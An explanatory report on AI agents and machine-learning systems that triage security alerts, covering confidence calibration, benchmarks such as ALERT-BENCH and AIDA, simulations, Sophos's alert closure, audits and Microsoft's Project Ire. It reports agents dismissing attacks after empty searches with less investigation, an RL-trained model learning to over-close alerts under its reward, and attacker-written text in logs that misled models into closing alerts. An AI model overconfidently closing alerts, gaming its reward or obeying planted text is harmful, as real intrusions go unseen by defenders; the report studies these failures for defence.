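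A fixed policy outside the model determines whether a verdict closes an alert. In the simplest policy that Canale tested, a benign verdict with a stated confidence of at least 0.7 closes the alert, and any other answer sends it to an analyst. The policy thus uses the stated confidence in place of a classifier's score.

### A confidence written as text

Unlike a classifier's score, an agent's stated confidence is a number in the text it generates. A language model also calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) it might write next, and these probabilities are closer to a classifier's score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated by one measure and badly by the other, and that other software usually receives only the text.

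Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are the better measure. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on how the two are compared, even for the same answers. But stated confidence can be far too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found cases in which it averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above the models' accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. The worst errors occurred when the token probabilities showed that the model was unsure, and those cases most need review. Models' internal calculations may provide better information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy there, but the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to it.

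Canale measured stated confidence on security alerts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Two of Google's Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18. Several small models that Canale trained for the task stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, because every training example contained that number, so a policy that required 0.9 would have accepted all their answers. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the token probability of the verdict instead, but did not test this.

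### Five designs that overlooked attacks

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays four days of recorded logs through a working alert system. It contains 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The agent starts with one alert and has to find everything else itself. An earlier test, in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), supplied the relevant traffic file with each of its 135 alerts, so it did not measure whether an agent could find the relevant data.

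Tsegai and colleagues compared five common designs, all using the model GPT-4.1:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and gives a verdict.
- ReAct makes up to five searches and chooses each one after seeing the previous result.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine criticises its own verdict and may revise it.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) writes and answers questions to check its verdict, then may revise it.

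All five designs missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Direct-Prompt, the simplest and cheapest, did best. CoVe processed more than six times as much text as Direct-Prompt and missed 70.2% of the attack alerts.

The agents often treated a search that returned no records as evidence that nothing was wrong. The table shows how often three of them dismissed an attack alert, depending on whether their searches found any.

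| Design | Attacks dismissed, no records found | Attacks dismissed, some records found |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine | 96.2% | 37.6% |

An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. The agent may have searched the wrong time window or machine. Of the 602 misses across all five designs, 211 came from investigations that found no records.

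An operator might not notice this habit, because the dismissals are usually correct. The agents also dismissed 937 harmless alerts after finding no records, so 82% of these dismissals were correct. Where attacks are rarer, the figure would be close to 100%, for the same reason that benign verdicts look accurate when nearly all files are harmless.

More searching did not stop ReAct from missing attacks. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. When ReAct and Direct-Prompt both found records about the same attack, they escalated it about equally often. ReAct did worse than Direct-Prompt overall mainly because it more often found no records.

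Having the model review its own verdicts made the results worse. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones, mostly by turning correct dismissals into false alarms. CoVe's review corrected 25 and made 132 wrong, and the number of attacks caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the ones it already had.

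The agents also put no extra work into dismissals, although nobody checks them. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Three other designs also searched less before dismissing, and Direct-Prompt showed no difference.

The five designs did not all miss the same attacks. Together they escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, so a system that ran all five and escalated every alert flagged by at least one would have missed only 11.6% of the attack alerts. It would have sent 342 alerts, or 27%, to analysts.

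*CORTEX* applies a similar rule to agents that each specialise in one kind of activity, such as unusual log-ins or password changes. An alert goes to an analyst if any agent escalates it. On alerts from real companies, this design had a false-positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools, but the median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds. The main results do not include the share of attacks missed.

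### A challenger, a judge and a stricter standard for dismissal

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, which gives a language model three roles. The Strategist chooses up to five searches per round and commits to a verdict. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge then decides or orders another round of searches, with a limit of three rounds.

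The Judge needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It can dismiss an alert only if there is evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the alert contains no sign of attack tools, scanning or abnormal behaviour. A search that returns no results is not enough to justify dismissal. Each role states a confidence, but no confidence threshold decides the outcome.

In one example, the Strategist classified seven successful log-ins to an email account within three minutes as an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary disputed this because there were no failed log-ins and no connections from outside the company, which fitted a mail program reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

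AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts, 18.4% of the total, and only 12 of those were harmless. It also found at least one record for every attack alert, using the same search tools as the five earlier designs. When those designs found nothing for an attack alert, they had missed records that were in the logs.

The Adversary and the Judge changed 31 verdicts, all correctly and all from attack to harmless. The Strategist had therefore already flagged every attack that AIDA caught, so the other two were not responsible for the fall in missed attacks. In a separate test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, but raised five false alarms compared with the full system's one.

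The Strategist's instructions probably explain much of the improvement. They state that a missed attack is far worse than an unnecessary escalation, that finding no related events does not make an alert harmless, and that the alert text may be the only evidence for scanning and similar alerts. Tsegai and colleagues refined AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. The comparison does not show how the five earlier designs would have performed with equally specific instructions.

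The advice about scanning also suited the test unusually well, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from web scanning. Two of the alert system's detection rules produced 220 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that escalated only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. No operator could have known this in advance, but it shows how little variety the test contained. AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not involve web scanning.

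AIDA also did well on a second recording, in which the attackers went on to crack passwords and steal data. It missed one of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. For the missed alert, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once, found nothing except the original alert and dismissed it, and the Adversary and the Judge agreed.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but size is a poor predictor of which ones will. With AIDA's instructions, the small model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, while a model with 13 times as many parameters as Qwen missed 39% of the attacks.

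### Attacks that disappear from the queue

In November 2026, Canale published a simulation of a company with 200 employees and computer systems modelled on those Google has publicly described. Detectors look for suspicious events, and the system combines their signals into a risk score from 0 to 1 for each person, machine or service. When a score is high enough, the system raises an alert, which a language model reviews.

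One attack can set off several alerts, so closing one of them may not hide the attack. Canale therefore counted an attack as lost only if the model closed every alert about it. In a two-day simulation, 39 attacks had raised alerts before the model saw them.

| Who reviews the alerts first | False positives a day | Attacks lost, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 (44%) |
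| Flash-Lite with limits on closing | 7.3 | 11 (28%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 (31%) |
| Gemini 4, running its own searches | 9.3 | 9 (23%) |

Without limits or searches, both models removed about 90% of the false positives but also missed 31% to 44% of the attacks. The limits in the third row let the model close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9. These limits reduced the number of attacks Flash-Lite missed from 17 to 11.

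Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how rare attacks are. Gemini 4 removed 29.4 false positives a day, which saves 588 a day at the earlier worked example's price of 20 per review. If a lost attack costs 10,000, the savings cover the losses only if the detectors catch fewer than about one attack every five days. If a lost attack costs 500,000, the limit is one attack in nearly nine months. The simulation contained about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of this size would face.

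Every event the models cited was real, but they misjudged what the events meant. Flash-Lite did worse when Canale removed information about employees' roles, usual hours and on-call duties. The share of all attacks still flagged after its review fell from 30% to 21%, and false positives did not fall.

Training can also teach a model to close too many alerts. Canale trained a small model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and earns points for good ones. Closing a false alarm earned 1 point, and closing an attack cost 1 point. Sending an alert for review earned half a point if it was an attack and nothing if it wasn't. If p is the probability of an attack, the average scores, leaving out smaller rewards for citing evidence, are:

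- closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- review: 0.5p

Closing an alert therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. In the worked example on costs, clearing a file made sense only when p was below 0.002.

Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about attack types it had never seen. After it, the model wrongly closed 43% to 86% of them across six training runs. Canale could not prove that the points system caused the increase, and a penalty five times as large for closing an attack alert gave mixed results.

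### Letting the model isolate machines

Canale also simulated letting the system act on Gemini's verdicts. Under the automatic policy, the system isolated the machine or account at once if the verdict was malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the verdict was benign, and sent the rest to an analyst. A stricter version required a confidence of 0.95. Under the alternative policy, an analyst reviewed every alert.

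| | Analyst reviews everything | Automatic at 0.8 | Automatic at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 | not reported |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes | not reported |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 | not reported |
| Automatic actions a day | 0 | 16 | 14 |
| Wrongful actions a day | not reported | 2 | 1.3 |

The automatic policy was about 20 minutes faster and needed 70 fewer reviews a day, but it contained only about half as many attacks. The median times also cover different sets of attacks, so part of the difference in speed may come from which attacks each policy contained.

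Raising the confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 only reduced the share of actions that hit a harmless target, such as an engineer dealing with an emergency, from one in eight to about one in eleven. If a confidence of 0.95 were well calibrated, the share would be at most one in twenty. For this kind of action, Microsoft requires detectors that have been right at least 99% of the time, which would allow one error in a hundred.

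The policy probably saved time by isolating machines automatically and missed attacks by closing alerts automatically. A company could let the model isolate machines but have an analyst review every benign verdict, though Canale did not test that combination. Canale recommends automatic action only where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage.

### Deciding first what the model may close

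Canale recommends a system that takes most decisions away from the model. Rare and severe warning signs go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9. The model reviews the rest and can close an alert only if it gives a benign verdict with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

Canale tested this system with Gemini 4 in three two-day simulations containing 209 attacks. The detectors raised alerts on 127 of them. Of these, 102 would have reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and only 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 missed none of those 25 and reduced false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

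In these tests, Gemini 4 mistakenly closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. One attack usually raises several alerts because the system spreads risk between connected people, machines and services.

Tests with small models show how much the system relies on safeguards other than the confidence requirement. When Canale replaced Gemini 4 with a small model that stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, the system missed 15 of the 25 attacks. The model's answers always met the confidence requirement, so only the rules based on risk and severity protected the other 102.

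Zero losses in 25 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%. Canale then ran three new simulations without changing the system, and Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it, or 17%. False positives again averaged 5.8 a day.

The system did much worse on unfamiliar types of attack. Canale had tuned the detection rules on 16 types and held out ten others. In the first three simulations, the system caught 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the held-out types (17%). Most of the missed attacks never raised an alert for the model to review, so no limit on closing alerts could have helped catch them.

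Attackers can also write some of the text that the model reads, such as the names of their own programs. In Canale's tests, commands addressed to the model rarely worked, but plausible false explanations sometimes led it to close an alert. The limits on closing reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. When a simulated attacker tried to hide seven attacks from the full system, all seven still reached an analyst, but seven attempts are too few to show that the system is safe from this tactic.

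### Amazon's replay of cloud incidents

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that their employer, Amazon Web Services, had built to investigate incidents in customers' cloud accounts. They replayed variations of 129 patterns from past incidents in specially prepared accounts, producing 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. Security engineers checked the reference answer for each case.

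The agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. However, the rejection rate calculated from the paper's separate figures for four kinds of incident is about 69%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The paper also cites records from security teams in which experienced analysts detect about 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. Those analysts worked on other cases and under time pressure, so the figures do not show that the agent would do better than them on the same alerts.

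The agent did worst on false alarms about malicious files, rejecting only 47.8% of them. It relied on a log that records actions in a cloud account, such as creating a user, but not what programs do inside a machine, so it lacked the evidence that would have cleared many of these files. When evidence was missing, this agent tended to escalate alerts, whereas the five designs in ALERT-BENCH tended to dismiss them.

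The agent sometimes reached a correct verdict without investigating thoroughly. In the attack cases, it found only 41.9% of the facts beyond the alert that engineers expected a good investigation to uncover. An analyst who took over would often have to investigate further.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares the systems by the attacks they missed and the false alarms they left for analysts. For Canale's systems, the first column counts only attacks that had already raised an alert. The tests used different alerts and models, so small differences between systems mean little.

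| System | Attacks lost | False alarms sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 40.4% | 0.1% |
| AIDA | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Amazon's agent | 2.9% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 4 with no limits (Canale) | 31% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 with limits, first simulations (Canale) | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 4 with limits, new simulations (Canale) | 3.1% | 29% |

The systems that missed few attacks mostly did so by sending more false alarms to analysts. AIDA is the exception, but nearly all the attacks in its test were web scans. AIDA's rules let the model dismiss any alert if the evidence is good enough, while Canale's limits keep the riskiest alerts away from the model, which gives some protection even when the model's judgement is poor.

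The false-alarm rates of AIDA and Amazon's agent matter more in real use, because attacks made up between 18% and 60% of the alerts in their tests but only about 0.01% in the large SOC mentioned earlier. If one of 10,000 daily alerts were an attack, the rates from the tests would give analysts about 117 false alarms a day with AIDA and 2,660 with Amazon's agent. At ten minutes each, analysts would spend about 20 hours a day on false alarms with AIDA and 443 with Amazon's agent.

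### What a replayed network leaves out

Many alerts make sense only to someone who knows the organisation. A log-in at 3 a.m. may be an intrusion or planned maintenance. *REFINE* (2026), which describes an alert-sorting system tested in a working SOC, says that verdicts depend on which machines matter most, how the business operates, how analysts handled similar alerts before and how much risk they accept. These factors differ between organisations and change quickly. Tsegai and colleagues note that their recordings lack records of approved maintenance and of what each account is for. An agent with that information might do better, but it could also make mistakes if the records were out of date.

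Simulated logs can also be unrealistically complete. Canale's simulated company records activity on every system and can link each event to a person or machine. When Canale ran the detectors on 58 days of real log-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they only once found activity by a team hired to imitate attackers, even when allowed 100 false positives a day. Those records came from a single source, so the system had little to connect.

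The labels used to score agents can be uncertain. ALERT-BENCH counts an alert as harmless if it matches no recorded attack step. Three of the 225 attack alerts came from log lines that differed from lines produced by harmless activity only in the time and a process number. AIDA missed all three, and no agent could have distinguished them from harmless alerts using the log line alone.

A replayed attacker also follows a fixed script, so these results don't show how a real intruder would react to losing access to a machine. The intruder may switch to another machine or start destroying data. The results also leave out the reactions of employees, who will call the help desk when their laptops are isolated.

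## What records of deployed systems show

Unlike replays and simulations, which use attacks that researchers chose, a live system has to process whatever arrives, and its operator cannot look up the correct verdicts afterwards. The most detailed public record of automatic alert closure comes from Sophos, whose analysts handle alerts for many client companies.

### How Sophos closes alerts

Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe a system that learns from the analysts' own decisions. When a Sophos analyst thinks an alert deserves a closer look, the analyst adds it to an investigation. The analyst closes other alerts as benign. AACT estimates the probability that an analyst would investigate a new alert:

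1. It gives the alert a category, using the detection rule that raised it or the alert's title with user names and similar details removed. Six months of alerts fell into 4,002 categories.
2. It calculates how often analysts investigated alerts in that category over the past day, week and month, both at the same client and across all clients.
3. It does the same for each user account, machine or program named in the alert, and keeps the highest rate.
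4. A decision-tree model combines these rates with other facts, such as how long ago the client last had an alert of this kind, into a score from 0 to 1.
5. If the score is below a threshold, the system closes the alert before an analyst sees it. Analysts receive the others in order of priority.

If analysts investigated 3 of the last 200 alerts in a category, for example, that category's rate is 1.5%. The system updates these counts within five minutes, so it can react to a new attack without retraining. If analysts start investigating alerts about one user account, later alerts about that account will score higher.

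A category with no recent decisions gets a rate of zero, the same as a category that analysts always dismiss. The model also uses the number of recent alerts and the time since the last one, which partly distinguish the two. Turcotte and colleagues mention that starting each new category from an assumed rate would be more principled.

Sophos sets the threshold according to how many missed alerts it is willing to accept. In tests on later alerts, a threshold of 0.5 was far too high, because the model recognised only 78% of the alerts that analysts had investigated. With a lower threshold, the model could close 34% of the test alerts while missing 1.5% of those that deserved investigation. The test left out alerts that an earlier version had already closed, which were probably the easiest ones.

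### What the 1.36% measures

Over six months, the live system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, or about 1.9 million. Turcotte and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 1.36%. It is tempting to read this as the share of closures that were wrong. But in the paper's tests, the false-negative rate is the share of alerts deserving investigation that the system closed. The paper does not spell out the denominator for the live figure, and the choice makes a large difference:

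| The 1.36% is a share of | Wrong closures in six months | Share of closures that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that deserved investigation | about 5,700 | 0.3% |
| Alerts that the system closed | about 25,700 | 1.36% |

The first row assumes that analysts investigated about 13% of all alerts, as they did in the data used to develop the system. This reading is more likely because it matches the paper's definition. Turcotte and colleagues add that the rate amounts to less than one wrong closure per client per week, which would require at least 220 clients on the first reading and about 990 on the second.

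As Canale's simulations showed, wrongly closing one alert does not always hide the attack. Sophos's investigations contained an average of about five alerts each. In all but two cases, the event that triggered a wrongly closed alert had also triggered another alert that stayed open.

However, two is a minimum, because Sophos measures its misses by sending analysts a sample of the alerts that the system would otherwise have closed. If the system closed every alert about an attack and none was in the sample, Sophos would not learn of the attack unless someone reported it later.

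The sample also gives rare categories more weight than they have in the full stream of alerts. This helps find errors that a simple random sample would probably miss, but it distorts the average error rate unless someone corrects for it. Suppose the system wrongly closes 0.1% of 99,000 alerts in a common category and 5% of 1,000 alerts in a rare one. The true error rate is about 0.15%, but a sample with equal numbers from both categories would suggest 2.55%. The paper does not say whether the 1.36% includes such a correction.

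### Closed alerts have no label

When an analyst reviews an alert, the analyst's decision gives the operator a label to compare with the system's score. Alerts that the system closes automatically get no such label, so the operator knows less about the system's accuracy on them than on the alerts that analysts review.

Training on the system's own verdicts would be risky, since DroidEvolver's performance collapsed as it retrained on its own errors. Sophos therefore leaves automatically closed alerts out of the training data. But the remaining alerts are unrepresentative, because most are ones that an earlier version scored too high to close. New labels for low-scoring alerts come only from the sample sent to analysts.

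Analysts' labels introduce their own errors. Both missed incidents at Sophos happened because analysts had mislabelled alerts. A single mistake matters most in a rare category. If analysts have handled only two alerts of a certain kind in the past month and wrongly dismissed one, the investigation rate drops from 100% to 50%. If they have handled 200, the same mistake lowers the rate by half a percentage point.

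Turcotte and colleagues say that customers usually report mislabelled alerts and that Sophos corrects them before it next trains the model. Until then, the live rates use the wrong labels. The researchers propose giving more weight to experienced analysts and to categories on which several analysts have agreed. They consider deliberate manipulation unlikely, because an attacker would have to trick analysts into dismissing a series of similar alerts, and anyone who could do that would already have a way past the analysts.

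### What an audit can establish

An operator can estimate the share of wrong closures by having analysts check a random sample. If a share p of closures is wrong, the probability that n checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean audit at 95% confidence, which is approximately 3/n. With 3,000 checks, the limit is 0.1%. It rises if the audit finds errors:

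| Wrong closures found in 3,000 checks | Upper limit on the true share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.35% |

At ten minutes each, 3,000 checks take 500 hours. If the auditors miss 17% of wrong closures, the error rate assumed for analysts in the earlier example, an audit that finds none supports an upper limit no lower than 0.12% on the rate of wrong closures.

Even a true error rate of 0.1% would mean 1,900 wrong closures among the 1.9 million alerts that Sophos closed. Where attacks are rare, an audit that finds no errors is weak evidence that the system can recognise them. If one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, a system that closed every alert would still have a 74% chance of showing no errors in an audit of 3,000 closures.

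Such a SOC would need a very large audit to find out what share of attacks the system misses. If it received 10,000 alerts a day, about 30 a month would come from attacks. If the system closed three of those, auditors would have to check 63% of all closures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Staging attacks and counting how many the system closes takes less work, but the result covers only the kinds of attack that someone thought to stage.

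### A cap on wasted reviews

Another way to judge a system is by how much of the analysts' time it wastes. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*, used 74,909 alerts from an Indonesian telecommunications company with over 100 million subscribers. The company's analysts had labelled about half of the alerts as threats. The study compared three methods for choosing which alerts to escalate, with a cap that allowed at most 10% of the escalated alerts to be benign:

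- An isolation forest gives an alert a high score if a few random splits of the data are enough to separate it from the others.
- An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce benign alerts. It gives a high score to alerts that it reproduces badly.
- A reinforcement-learning policy learns which alerts to escalate from a system of rewards.

The first two methods described each alert with seven features, which produced only 503 different combinations. Alerts with the same combination always got the same score, so the researchers ranked groups of identical alerts instead of single ones. All three methods met the cap when they escalated their 32 highest-scoring groups. When the researchers ranked single alerts instead, the isolation forest did equally well, but the other two methods did much worse and exceeded the cap:

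| Method | Benign share, top 32 groups | Benign share, top 10,487 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Autoencoder | 0.7% | 13.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 50.3% |

By the second measure, the reinforcement-learning policy did no better than random choice. Ghifiardi and Rachman consider only the ranking by groups valid, because a cut-off by single alerts splits a group with equal scores. Yet their follow-up raises doubts about the group figures. They gave analysts 826 alerts from the isolation forest's top 55 groups, which supposedly also met the cap, but only 37.7% of those alerts were threats by the company's original labels. They do not explain the contradiction.

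The cap also doesn't limit missed threats. The isolation forest's 10,487 alerts included only about a quarter of all the threats and missed more than 27,000. A team that wants to fill a review queue with worthwhile cases might accept that, but if the system automatically closed all the remaining alerts, each missed threat would be a false clearance.

The labels may also be less independent of the company's alert software than they seem. One of the seven features was the category that the software had assigned. Used alone, it ranked a randomly chosen threat above a randomly chosen benign alert 99.5% of the time, compared with 72% for the best of the three methods. The software's categories may be very good, but analysts may also have tended to follow them, or the company may have revised its rules to match past verdicts. In either of those last two cases, a system that predicted the labels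 well would partly be reproducing the software's categories. Ghifiardi and Rachman recommend checking for this before anyone deploys the methods. In their follow-up, three analysts who reviewed the same 2,000 alerts escalated 62%, 24% and 17% of them.

Models that work well at one organisation may also do poorly at another. Without retraining, the isolation forest and the autoencoder both did slightly worse than chance on 237,783 alerts from an Indonesian health agency. The agency's software recorded different information, so the researchers had to use substitutes, such as a credibility rating in place of traffic direction.

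### When the right answer changes

Labels can also go out of date. An internet address used in an attack justifies an escalation today, but once the company's firewall blocks that address, analysts may dismiss the next alert about it. *REFINE*, by researchers at Baidu and East China Normal University, treats such changes as the main difficulty in automating SOC work.

The system writes the analysts' criteria into a document of a few thousand tokens, which a language-model agent follows. It tests the document on 100 past alerts, revises it in response to the agent's mistakes, and repeats. It accepts a version only if the agent escalates all the past alerts that analysts escalated. If no version passes, all alerts go to people.

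The researchers then tested the accepted versions on 150 later alerts in each of four scenarios. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Type of alert | Threats among later alerts | Threats escalated | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 100% | 63.0% |
| Suspicious programs on a machine | 60 | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| Theft of log-in credentials | 19 | 100% | 53.7% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98.3% |

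In an average run, the agent automatically closed about 80 alerts for suspicious programs, and about 12 of those (roughly 15%) were threats. The document it used had led to no such mistakes on earlier alerts, so perfect performance on past alerts did not guarantee the same on later ones.

The perfect scores in the other scenarios are also based on few threats. Catching five out of five is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 45%, and catching 19 out of 19 is consistent with a miss rate of up to 15%. The test counts an alert as a threat only if the company's analysts escalated it, so it cannot show whether they dismissed any real attacks.

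The alerts about stolen credentials show how quickly the criteria can become outdated. Accuracy fell from 90.7% on the earlier alerts to 53.7% on the later ones, although nearly all came from the same detection rule. Most of the later harmless alerts involved programs absent from the earlier alerts, such as newly installed security tools. The agent correctly closed 87.5% of harmless alerts about familiar programs but only 47.4% of those about new ones. It sent the others to analysts, so this change created more work for them but did not let attacks through.

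*REFINE* responds to such changes by discarding the old examples and writing a new document from recent alerts. It does this when accuracy falls significantly or when a team finds even one missed threat in a sample of automatically closed alerts. How quickly the team finds a missed threat depends on the sample size. If 0.1% of closures are wrong, a team that checks 20 a day will take 50 days on average to find a wrong one.

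### Project Ire and the files that other tools could not classify

The systems described so far remove easy cases from the analysts' queue. Microsoft has also tried to automate the hard ones. In August 2025, its *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* presented an agent that reverse-engineers files without any information about their origin.

Ire first identifies a file's type and structure, then uses standard analysis tools to map the paths the program can take when it runs. A language model examines the important functions one at a time and adds each finding to a chain of evidence. It can call further tools, such as decompilers, which turn machine code into something closer to the original source. Before the final verdict, Ire can call a validator, which compares the claims in its report with the chain of evidence and with statements from human experts. In one case, Ire flagged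 a function as possibly obstructing analysis, and the validator marked the claim as unsupported. Ire still correctly classified the file as malicious based on its other behaviour, which included shutting down antivirus programs.

Microsoft tested Ire on two sets of files. The first consisted of Windows drivers, programs that let the operating system control hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database and the harmless ones from Windows Update. The second set contained nearly 4,000 files that were waiting for expert review because none of Microsoft's automated systems could classify them.

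| | Windows drivers | Files awaiting experts |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98% | 89% |
| Recall | 83% | 26% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 4% |

The figures imply that slightly more than half of the files in each set were malware, so a different mix does not explain the lower precision. For 4,000 hard files, they correspond to approximately these counts:

| | Called malicious | Called benign | Total |
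|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 580 | 1,640 | 2,220 |
| Harmless | 70 | 1,710 | 1,780 |
| Total | 650 | 3,350 | 4,000 |

Ire's benign verdicts on the hard files were right only about half the time, which is too unreliable to clear any file, so about 84% of the files would still need an expert. Its malicious verdicts were much more useful. At the prices in the earlier worked example, blocking a file with an 11% chance of being harmless costs 44 on average, more than a ten-minute review at 20 but far less than a ten-hour analysis at 1,200. Automatic blocking can therefore make sense for hard files even at a precision too low for easy ones.

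Ire would be a poor choice for scanning every file. At a 2% false-positive rate, it would flag about 20,000 harmless files a day in the million-file stream. Its precision was high because other tools had already removed most of the harmless files.

Files and alerts that a system declines to judge can contain a large share of the threats. Turcotte and colleagues tested DeepCase, an older tool that does not score alerts unlike those it has learned from. In a public collection, it left an average of 8,558 alerts unscored, about three-quarters of them malicious. An operator who closed the unscored alerts to save time would have let most of those threats through.

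Microsoft points out that nobody can check a malware verdict by computation alone. Experts supply the reference answers, and they can be wrong. Mike Walker, a Microsoft research manager who works on the Ire agent, says in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that it contradicted an expert in several cases and turned out to be right, but he gives no count. If such cases were common, some of Ire's apparent errors would be correct verdicts.

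In June 2026, Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* reported that Ire had classified a file as malicious after one run, when only 1 of 72 scanners on VirusTotal had flagged it. The file was a program that gives attackers remote access to a computer. Ire noted that one function's name suggested interference with network traffic, but it did not report any interception because the function actually made the malware start with Windows. The file also contained the text "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda", which includes the name of a known hacking group. Microsoft warns that planted text like this could bias a language model.

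The case shows that Ire can recognise malware that most scanners miss, but not how often it does so. Microsoft's researchers already had good reason to suspect the file, because they had found it by searching for behaviour that matched a published report on the same malware family. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still quoted the 2025 driver results and said that the agent "will ship" in Defender as Binary Analyzer. Ire's published error rates therefore come from early tests, not regular use.

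### Infected machines already marked as clean

In autumn 2026, several companies released models that answer a fixed question, such as whether an alert is benign, with a probability instead of text. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) suggests closing an alert if the probability that it is benign is above 0.97, escalating it as a likely incident if it is below 0.6, and having analysts examine the alerts in between. At the prices in the worked example, the upper threshold is too lenient, because closing an alert with a 3% chance of being an attack has an expected cost of 300, while a review costs 20.

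Intezer, a company that sells automated alert investigation, argues in the article that even a perfectly calibrated probability can mislead. Suppose an alert reads "malware detected, threat quarantined, low severity". Most such alerts are harmless by the time anyone reads them, so a calibrated model should close them with high confidence. But the model has no information showing that the quarantine failed on one particular machine.

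Intezer says security software often reports a threat as dealt with while it is still active. It scanned the memory of computers in response to 82,000 alerts and found active infections on about 2,600 machines. In 51% of those cases, the security software had already reported the threat as dealt with. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* appears to give the same result as a share of all scans, just over 1.6%.

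Both figures support the case for buying Intezer's product. The scans also covered only about 0.3% of the 25 million alerts in the company's data. If Intezer mostly scanned machines that already looked suspicious, the rate among ordinary alerts would be lower.

The problem does not depend on Intezer's numbers, and it also affects audits. An auditor who reads only the original alert will read that the security software removed the threat and will agree that the system was right to close the alert. To find this kind of error, the auditor has to collect new evidence from the machine, which takes longer than the ten minutes assumed for each check.

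## What studies of analysts show

Audits, training labels and the review path all rely on analysts to judge cases correctly. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes a randomised trial that provides the most direct evidence on how a machine's verdict affects their judgement. The trial concerns phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files, rather than malware files. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested.

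People often follow automated advice too readily, which researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes how this can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. In a SOC, an analyst might confirm a false alarm or leave an alert about a real attack closed.

### A trial with planted errors

Microsoft's agent examines suspicious emails that employees have reported. It gives each one a verdict of malicious or not malicious, with a short written reason. In normal use, it closes the emails it judges not malicious, and analysts see only the rest.

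Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and assigned them at random to three groups:

- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the emails it called malicious came first.
- 59 saw the emails in the same kind of order but without verdicts, and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

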